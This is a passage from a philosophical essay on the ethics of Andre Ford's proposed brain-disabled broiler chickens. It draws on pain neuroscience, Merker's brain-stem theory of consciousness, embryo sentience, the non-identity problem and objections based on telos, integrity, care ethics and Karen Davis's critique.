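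That suggests a surgeon can prevent at least one sign of pain by removing part of the forebrain, which seems to support Ford's proposal. But when Gentle and colleagues cut the beak first and removed the region six days later, the birds still pecked less. The region may be needed to learn that pecking hurts, but not to feel the pain. If so, Ford's surgery might not relieve a broiler that was already lame.

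The other study bears more directly on Ford's claim because it used decerebrate chickens, the nearest thing to Ford's bird that anyone has studied. These chickens have lost the use of the cerebrum, which includes the pallium. According to Nasr and colleagues, Gentle found that they showed the same range of pain behaviours as intact chickens.

This is hard to reconcile with the beak experiment, in which losing one region of the forebrain eliminated a pain behaviour. The two results may concern different kinds of behaviour. To peck less, a bird has to hold back from something it would otherwise want to do, while lower parts of the brain might be able to produce a limp on their own.

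### Two readings of the decerebrate chicken

Nasr and colleagues argue that if chickens without a forebrain still behave as though in pain, the same behaviour in an intact chicken with arthritis does not show that it feels pain. It might all be nociception. *Decerebrate mammalian preparations* (2005), a review for laboratory scientists, similarly holds that a mammal whose cortex and thalamus no longer work has neither pain nor consciousness. Ford could accept all of this. He could even accept Gentle's view that ordinary chickens consciously feel pain, provided that the feeling depends on the forebrain and the brain stem produces only the limp.

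Decerebrate chickens may instead act as if they are in pain because they are. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker did not discuss these birds, but his work is the main reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), he argues that the upper brain stem produces the basic conscious state and that the cortex elaborates what the animal is conscious of. By "conscious" he means having any experience at all, however simple. The system he describes runs from the roof of the midbrain to the hypothalamus, and all vertebrates have it. It combines information about the animal's needs, its surroundings and its possible next actions.

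Part of his evidence comes from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who described 750 operations for epilepsy. The patients were awake and talking under local anaesthetic, and they never lost consciousness as the surgeons removed large pieces of cortex. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because every patient still had plenty of cortex left.

The animal evidence is stronger. Rats that have lost the whole cortex still groom, play, swim, defend themselves and mate. Females that lost it soon after birth can raise pups. Cats that lost it in infancy find their way around by sight and touch, and can learn to choose between two visual patterns in a maze. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* reported that some children born with most of the cortex missing, a condition called hydranencephaly, learned to turn on a toy with a switch.

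Adults with massive damage to both sides of the cortex usually end up in a vegetative state, which seems to count against Merker's view. He replies that such damage also disrupts the brain stem, which normally receives a lot of input from the cortex. For instance, a cat that loses the visual areas on one side of its brain appears blind to everything on the opposite side. If a surgeon then damages part of the midbrain, the cat can again turn towards moving objects. So some of the blindness must have come from an imbalance in the midbrain rather than from the missing cortex.

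If Merker is right, Ford's surgeon would leave intact the part of the brain that matters most for consciousness. The timing would also be a problem, because Ford needs to operate early, before the bird has suffered, and the children and cats in Merker's evidence lost the cortex early but kept a good deal of function. An adult human who loses the cortex is more likely to lose consciousness too. Nobody knows whether chickens follow the same pattern.

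Some critics replied that Merker's definition of consciousness was too broad. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007), a commentary published with his article, objects that the definition leaves out self-reflective thought, which nothing the rats or the children do seems to require. This may be true, but it does not help Ford's case, because a chicken does not have to reflect on its pain to feel it.

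A more damaging objection is that complex behaviour does not prove experience. Merker's own article describes absence seizures, in which patients stare blankly and stop responding for a few seconds, yet some carry on with what they were doing, or even keep talking, and remember nothing afterwards. Merker would answer that these seizures involve the upper brain stem, so they fit his theory. But they still show that a creature can do elaborate things while apparently unaware of them, and the rats might be like that all the time.

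The evidence does not settle which reading is correct. Merker's case is strong enough that Ford was not justified in assuming his first premise, and Karen Davis was right to question whether the surgery would work. A surgeon could try to meet Merker's objection by cutting below the midbrain. But that would also cut off the hypothalamus, which helps control body temperature and growth, and Ford needs his birds to grow.

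### How early would the surgery have to be?

Operating on the day of hatching might be too late. In their systematic review, *Development of the capacity to suffer in embryos and chicks*, Mace and Knight (2025) concluded that chickens may be able to suffer by the 18th day in the egg, three days before they hatch, and probably earlier. In one study they reviewed, a painful stimulus affected the blood pressure of 18-day embryos, and a local anaesthetic reduced the effect.

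That result shows nociception, but whether nociception involves suffering is as uncertain in an embryo as in an adult. Another paper in the same review argued from brain recordings that chicks probably stay in a sleep-like, unconscious state until they hatch. Kollmansperger, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Nociception in Chicken Embryos, Part II*, found that normal electrical activity in the brain begins on day 13, but they detected no response to heat or electric shocks, even on day 19. They also cite earlier work in which embryos moved normally without any electrical activity in the cerebrum. If Mace and Knight are right, the surgery Ford proposes would have to be done inside the egg.

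### If the surgery does not work

If Ford's bird can still feel, it could be in pain from the loss of its feet, the tubes in its body and the electrodes that shock its muscles as it hangs in a frame. When farmers trim the beaks of older chickens, the cut nerves grow into tangled masses that fire spontaneously, much like the nerves in a human amputee's painful stump. The nerves in the bird's leg stumps might do the same. Gentle's chickens got relief from a companion, a heap of wood shavings or the search for a nest, but Ford's bird would have none of these. Its life would be more like that of the chickens in the bare cage, which spent 93% of their time dealing with the pain.

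The bird might also suffer less than this suggests. Without a pallium it may be unable to feel dread or boredom, and it would never have to put weight on a bad leg. But it could easily be worse off than an ordinary broiler.

The invented welfare scores used earlier can illustrate how much this risk matters. An ordinary broiler scored −10 and Ford's bird 0, on the assumption that it felt nothing. Let *q* be the chance that Ford's bird does feel, and −*s* its score if so. Its expected score is then −*qs*, which is worse than the broiler's whenever *qs* is greater than 10. If a feeling bird's life would be twice as bad as a broiler's, Ford's bird has the worse expected score when *q* is above one-half. If it would be four times as bad, *q* only has to be above one-quarter.

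Occasional surgical mistakes matter much less than an error in the theory behind the operation, which would make it fail for every bird on the farm. If the operation worked in principle but failed on 1% of 800 million birds, 8 million chickens a year would go through this while awake. That is horrible, but with *s* at 40 the average score would be −0.4, far better than −10.

If the chickens did feel pain, the farmer would probably not notice. A lame broiler limps, and an inspector can count the limping birds in a shed. Ford's bird could not limp, sit down, fly from a perch or move away from whatever was hurting it, so none of the behavioural tests described above would work on it. Its heart rate or blood pressure might rise, but the brain stem can produce those changes by reflex, so they would not prove that the bird felt pain.

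Researchers could test some birds after the brain surgery but before removing their feet, for example by seeing whether they learned to avoid a place where they had been hurt. If the birds learned to avoid it, that would be a strong reason not to build the farm, though a sceptic could point out that rats without a cortex do as well as normal rats on several learning tests and may still feel nothing. Birds that did not learn to avoid it might still have felt the pain but failed to learn from it, as Shriver's mice might have.

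## Can a chicken that feels nothing be wronged?

If the surgery works and Ford's bird feels nothing, it has no moral status on most views in animal ethics. Utilitarians count feelings or preferences, and the bird has neither. Sandøe and colleagues explain that, among animal rights theorists, Gary Francione gives rights to all sentient animals, while Tom Regan gives them only to "subjects-of-a-life", a narrower group with a fairly sophisticated mental life. Ford's bird would belong to neither group. Some philosophers believe that every living thing has moral status, but on that view the bird would have no more protection than a bean plant. Ford's comparison of the chicken with an orchid would be roughly right.

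### Singer's brainless bird

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer seems to have approved of such a bird almost six years before the press noticed Ford. In *The practical ethicist*, an interview Salon published on 8 May 2006, the interviewer asked him whether it would be ethically acceptable to genetically engineer a brainless bird and grow it only for meat. Singer called the idea "an ethical improvement on the present system" because it would end the birds' suffering. He said much the same about a chicken without wings, as long as it had no leftover instincts comparable to phantom pain.

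The interviewer asked whether the bird would be acceptable, and Singer said it would be better than what farmers do now, which doesn't quite answer the question. Elsewhere in the interview he said people should pay a few cents more for eggs so that hens can enjoy their lives, and his one piece of advice to readers was to avoid factory-farm products. He could consistently think that brainless birds are better than ordinary broilers and that nobody should farm either.

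Singer's remark became linked to Ford later. In *Should We Genetically “Disenhance” Animals on Factory Farms to Improve Their “Welfare”?*, Davis quotes it without a date, discusses Ford in the next paragraph, and says that both men equate removing the brain with removing suffering. But the interviewer had asked Singer about a bird engineered without a brain. Ford's chick hatches with a working brain, and a surgeon then disables part of it.

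### What the chick loses

That difference matters because of the non-identity problem, a puzzle about acts that seem to wrong someone who would not have existed without them. Clare Palmer, one of Sandøe's co-authors, applied it to disenhancement in 2011. One of her examples is a breeder who could get a healthy mongrel from her bulldog but chooses to produce a pedigree bulldog with serious health problems. If the pedigree dog's life is still worth living, it is hard to say that the breeder harmed him, because the healthy mongrel would have been a different dog.

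A hen bred to be blind is in the same position. Nobody took her sight away, and if the breeder had chosen differently, a different hen would have hatched. Palmer concluded that breeding the hen blind neither harms nor benefits her. This conclusion rules out both the critics' claim that the breeder deprived the hen of sight and the supporters' claim that she is better off without it.

Palmer restricted her argument to changes made before an individual exists and explicitly excluded surgery, so it does not defend Ford's proposal. Sandøe and colleagues make the same point about rights, arguing that blinding sighted chickens would take away a capacity the birds already had, whereas breeding blind ones takes nothing from any bird. Ford's chick would lose its sight along with every other experience. Regan might not count a newly hatched chick as a subject-of-a-life, but Francione's view would protect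 it.

The operation can still wrong the chick even though, as Ford could point out, the farmer hatches it only to operate on it and it would otherwise not exist. Parents who have a child only so that it can work in the family mine cannot defend sending it down the mine by saying that it would otherwise not exist. Once the child exists, they can treat it well or badly, just as the farmer can with the chick.

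He has a better defence if he compares the chick's possible futures. On the invented scores used earlier, life as an ordinary broiler was worth −10, so an operation on the first day would spare the chick a bad life. For his purposes, surgery has an advantage over breeding because he can claim to have helped a particular bird.

But a painless death would help that bird just as much, since in both cases its experiences stop and never start again. The only difference is that Ford's farmer can fatten the body for six weeks, which doesn't benefit the chick. Ford's defence is therefore the one people give for putting down an animal with no prospect of a decent life. That defence is easiest to accept when nobody can improve the animal's prospects. Here, the farmer who arranges the operation could instead keep the bird properly or leave the egg unhatched.

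### The chick, the embryo and the grown body

A scientist could also produce a chicken that feels nothing by altering an embryo in the egg before it can feel, or by growing a chicken's body that never has a higher brain.

In Monsó and Hintze's thought experiment, scientists alter a pig embryo so that the pig, Wilbur, has no unpleasant feelings. Monsó and Hintze chose an altered embryo to avoid the non-identity problem. They assume that the same pig would have existed without the change, so the scientists took something from him. Palmer similarly thought that feeding hens a chemical that blinded their embryos could harm or benefit the chickens that developed from those embryos.

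Both examples involve an animal that grows up able to feel something. Wilbur becomes a pig with friends and pleasures, so it makes sense to ask whether his life is poorer than it might have been. But if moral status requires sentience, an embryo that never becomes sentient has no moral status when the scientist alters it and never acquires any. The organism loses a future, but it is never a chicken that people could wrong by depriving it of that future.

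Many people will find it odd that the timing should matter so much when the finished birds might be identical, as Palmer acknowledged about her own cases. One alternative is an impersonal view, on which one state of the world can be worse than another without being worse for anybody. A farm of contented chickens would then be better than a farm of insentient ones, however the insentient ones came about. But Palmer pointed out that this view might also commit people to producing more animals until one more would reduce total happiness.

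Scientists have already done something like the embryo case in a mammal. *When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026) discusses mice that Kaganovsky and colleagues genetically modified so that much of the cerebral cortex and hippocampus would not develop. The researchers then filled the space with human neural organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, to study brain development and disease. Nobody has done the same to a chicken for food, and the method might not work in chickens because their forebrains are different.

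The third possibility resembles a proposal by Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi (2025). In *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, they discussed using stem cells to make "bodyoids", human or animal bodies that could not be conscious or perceive anything. They focused on human bodyoids as a source of organs, but also suggested using animal bodyoids for experiments that could not cause pain and for meat that would not require killing a sentient creature. They considered the ethical concerns substantial, especially for human bodyoids.

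At least one company has shown interest in the general idea. Mullin (2026) reported in *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow 'Organ Sacks' to Replace Animal Testing* that R3 Bio had been pitching structures that would contain all the typical organs except a brain. These would replace laboratory animals, and the company eventually hoped to make human ones. R3 has disputed some of the coverage. According to the technology site dev.ua, R3 states on its website that it works only with microscopic structures in cell cultures.

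Henry Greely told Wired that people would probably be comfortable believing that a living entity "without a brain at all" cannot feel pain. They would not have the same reassurance about Ford's chicken, which would keep the brain stem it needs to grow. Greely also expected a strong "yuck factor", depending partly on how the things look and behave.

Ford's chicks and altered embryos would both still come from eggs laid by ordinary hens. Each hen can produce many chicks, so there would be far fewer sentient birds than on a broiler farm, but their keepers would still owe those hens a decent life. A body grown from stem cells might not require a breeding flock.

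If an animal's moral status depends on sentience, Ford picked the hardest of the three methods to defend, because the other two could produce the same meat without operating on a bird that can feel. This may explain why the MetaFilter commenter objected to the surgery but not to a mutant without a conscious brain.

### Telos and integrity

Some critics of disenhancement base their case on an animal's telos rather than its feelings. An animal's telos is its nature, the needs and interests that make it the kind of animal it is. John Webster, whom Sandøe and colleagues quote, calls it "the pigness of a pig". He thinks a stall that prevents a pregnant sow from behaving normally is an insult to her telos, even if nobody can find evidence of physical or emotional stress.

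Bernard Rollin had made telos, an animal's nature, central to his account of animal welfare, but he did not think changing it was wrong in itself. He wrote that "telos is not sacred", and that people should instead respect the interests that follow from it. He had no moral objection to changing animals' nature if this would make them happier without harming or endangering other animals, people or the environment. Sandøe and colleagues add that a hen bred blind has a different telos from a sighted hen, so breeding her does not disrespect her telos.

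Rollin's permission does not obviously extend to Ford's proposal, because it requires that the animal become happier, and a bird with no feelings isn't happy. The chick also has a telos before the operation, with interests in scratching, feeding and staying near other chickens. Ford might say that surgery removes these interests without frustrating them, just as a doctor can cure a craving for cigarettes without frustrating it. But the doctor's patient, unlike the chicken, can still enjoy the result. Sandøe and colleagues accept that a neutered cat, unlike a hen bred blind, has lost something it once had, and the chick loses much more than the cat.

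Webster could instead adopt perfectionism, the view that a good life partly consists in doing what one's species characteristically does, whether or not it feels good. On this view, a bird without feet that never scratches, pecks or sees another chicken would have about the worst life a chicken can have. Sandøe and colleagues reply that perfectionists have not explained why something should matter morally when it does not matter to the animal, or to any other animal or human involved.

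Monsó and Hintze use Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give people pleasant experiences for life. Many people would refuse to plug in, partly because they want real relationships. This suggests that, at least for humans, how a life feels isn't the only thing that makes it good. The argument also has some force for Wilbur, who still has companions but can no longer miss them.

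The experience machine argument has much less force for Ford's finished bird, because people who refuse the machine already care about their friends, while the bird cannot care about anything. A perfectionist can still insist that the bird's life is going badly, but would then have to explain why a gardener does not wrong a bonsai by preventing it from growing to full size.

Objections based on animal integrity have a similar problem. Integrity roughly means an animal's wholeness, which people should not break up for their own purposes. The idea can be made less abstract by considering what wholeness means for the animal itself. Monsó and Hintze describe individuality as a good in its own right. They note that one pig is scared of humans, another is grouchy when hungry, and each has its own life to lead. If breeders disenhanced a whole herd, its members would become more alike. But Monsó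 and Hintze discuss only animals that keep some of their feelings. They leave aside animals with no mental life, partly because disgust might make such animals impossible to sell.

Ford's birds would have no personalities, and a farmer could replace any one of them with another of the same size. A chick has at least the beginnings of a personality, which the surgeon would destroy. Here too, the objection applies to the operation but has little force against using a body that never had a personality.

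### Domination and care

Murphy and Kabasenche make a different objection, which concerns the people as much as the animals. They draw on ecofeminism, which connects the exploitation of animals with the oppression of women, and on the ethics of care, which gives moral weight to relationships and to meeting the needs of those who depend on us.

Murphy and Kabasenche compare disenhancement with lobotomy. Men outnumbered women in American state hospitals, but women made up 60% of lobotomy patients. Of the first 20 patients of Walter Freeman, who brought the operation to the United States, 17 were women. Psychiatrists believed that women could return to domestic life after the operation more easily than men could return to their careers. The surgery may have relieved some patients' distress, but it also made them easier to manage. Murphy and Kabasenche think that disenhancement likewise looks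 kind only if one ignores who has the power and who benefits.

This comparison fits Ford's project better than it fits hornless cattle, because he wanted to operate on the brain and let farmers keep the birds closer together.

They also argue that disenhancement makes it harder for farmers to have meaningful relationships with their animals, which they believe benefit both. They cite a study in which cows gave more milk when their caretakers had more empathy and enjoyed their work more. An animal that is less aware of its surroundings can respond less to the person caring for it, and on Ford's farm no such relationship would be possible.

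A broiler seems to have little relationship with its farmer to lose, because a farmer with 40,000 birds in a shed for six weeks cannot get to know many of them. Murphy and Kabasenche accept that industrial farming is bad for these relationships, but say that people should at least not make things worse. Yet the relationship would also end if everyone ate beans instead of chicken, and hardly anyone would think that wronged the chickens. The loss of the relationship therefore cannot be what makes Ford's farm wrong, though it may be a real loss to some farmers.

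The charge of domination also applies only if there is somebody to dominate, such as a chick that a surgeon operates on so that it will fit a crowded building. If nobody with feelings ever existed, the only remaining criticism is of the people involved. Murphy and Kabasenche criticise their motives, regarding it as suspect to want better lives for animals only if production and efficiency do not suffer. Adam Henschke has similarly argued that the industry's real reason for disenhancement would be to make more money while reducing criticism.

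*Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* replies that a company's employees may not share its reasons. A welfare scientist at a poultry company might sincerely want to reduce suffering, though her employer may limit her choice of projects. Ford was a student with no poultry business to protect. Palmer also thought that people could carry out such projects with humility and compassion. Bad motives are likely in an industry that has passed over simpler improvements, but the idea does not require them.

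Murphy and Kabasenche also present supporters of disenhancement with a dilemma. If suffering is the basic problem with animal farming, there is no reason to stop at modest changes such as removing horns, and the logical end is livestock that cannot feel anything, which is close to what Ford's farm would contain. If the basic problem is oppression, disenhancement leaves it in place and may make people complacent about it. Someone who believes that only welfare matters can readily accept livestock that feel nothing, so the argument will mainly persuade people who already think that oppression is wrong apart from the suffering it causes.

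### Karen Davis's case against Ford

Very few academic papers discuss Ford by name. Sandøe and colleagues, who submitted their paper in November 2012, do not mention him, and neither do Monsó and Hintze. *Chicken Run* does, but it comes from his own college and is about design. Philosophers had little need of his example because they had already invented similar creatures, such as "football birds" and "animal microcephalic lumps", which grow like normal animals but have no higher brain function.

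The most direct criticism comes from Karen Davis, the founder of United Poultry Concerns. She made it in 2018 in response to a prize-winning essay on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, in which the student Jonathan Latimer defended genetically changing farm animals so that they cannot feel pain. Davis treats Ford's farm as an extreme form of the same idea.

Davis mainly argues that "suffering" includes any wound, injury or harm to a sentient individual, whether or not the individual feels it. For example, a person with a malignant tumour is suffering in this sense, though they may notice nothing until the disease has progressed. On this definition, Ford's surgery takes the chicken's suffering to the limit rather than removing it, because it destroys the bird's biological and psychological integrity.

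The tumour harms the patient before anyone feels it, largely because it will later cause pain or death, but Ford's finished bird has no later experiences to lose. Davis's own definition also requires a sentient individual, so it fits the chick during the operation but not the body that hangs in the frame for the next six weeks. Ford could accept that the bird is badly injured. He and Davis disagree about whether an unfelt injury matters, and calling the injury "suffering" obscures that disagreement.

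She also suggests that the bird might keep some bodily memory of what it was, comparable to a phantom limb. She points out that factory-farmed chickens that have never touched the ground still scratch at soil when they get the chance. If the bird still experienced anything like this, the surgery would have failed, so the possibility is not an objection to an operation that works.

Davis adds in *Should Farm Animals Be Genetically Modified to Remove Their Capacity to Feel* (2018) that few people would support such a scheme if its supposed beneficiaries were human. This is her best argument. If an orphanage were so terrible that its managers proposed to cut off each baby's higher brain on arrival, nearly everyone would tell them to fix the orphanage or close it, even if the surgery worked perfectly and spared the babies years of misery.

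A baby has far more to lose than a chick, including decades of life and relationships that no chicken could have. This explains much of the horror, but probably not all of it. The managers are also offering to relieve a misery that they would cause and could prevent, and Ford's farmer would be doing the same with the chick.
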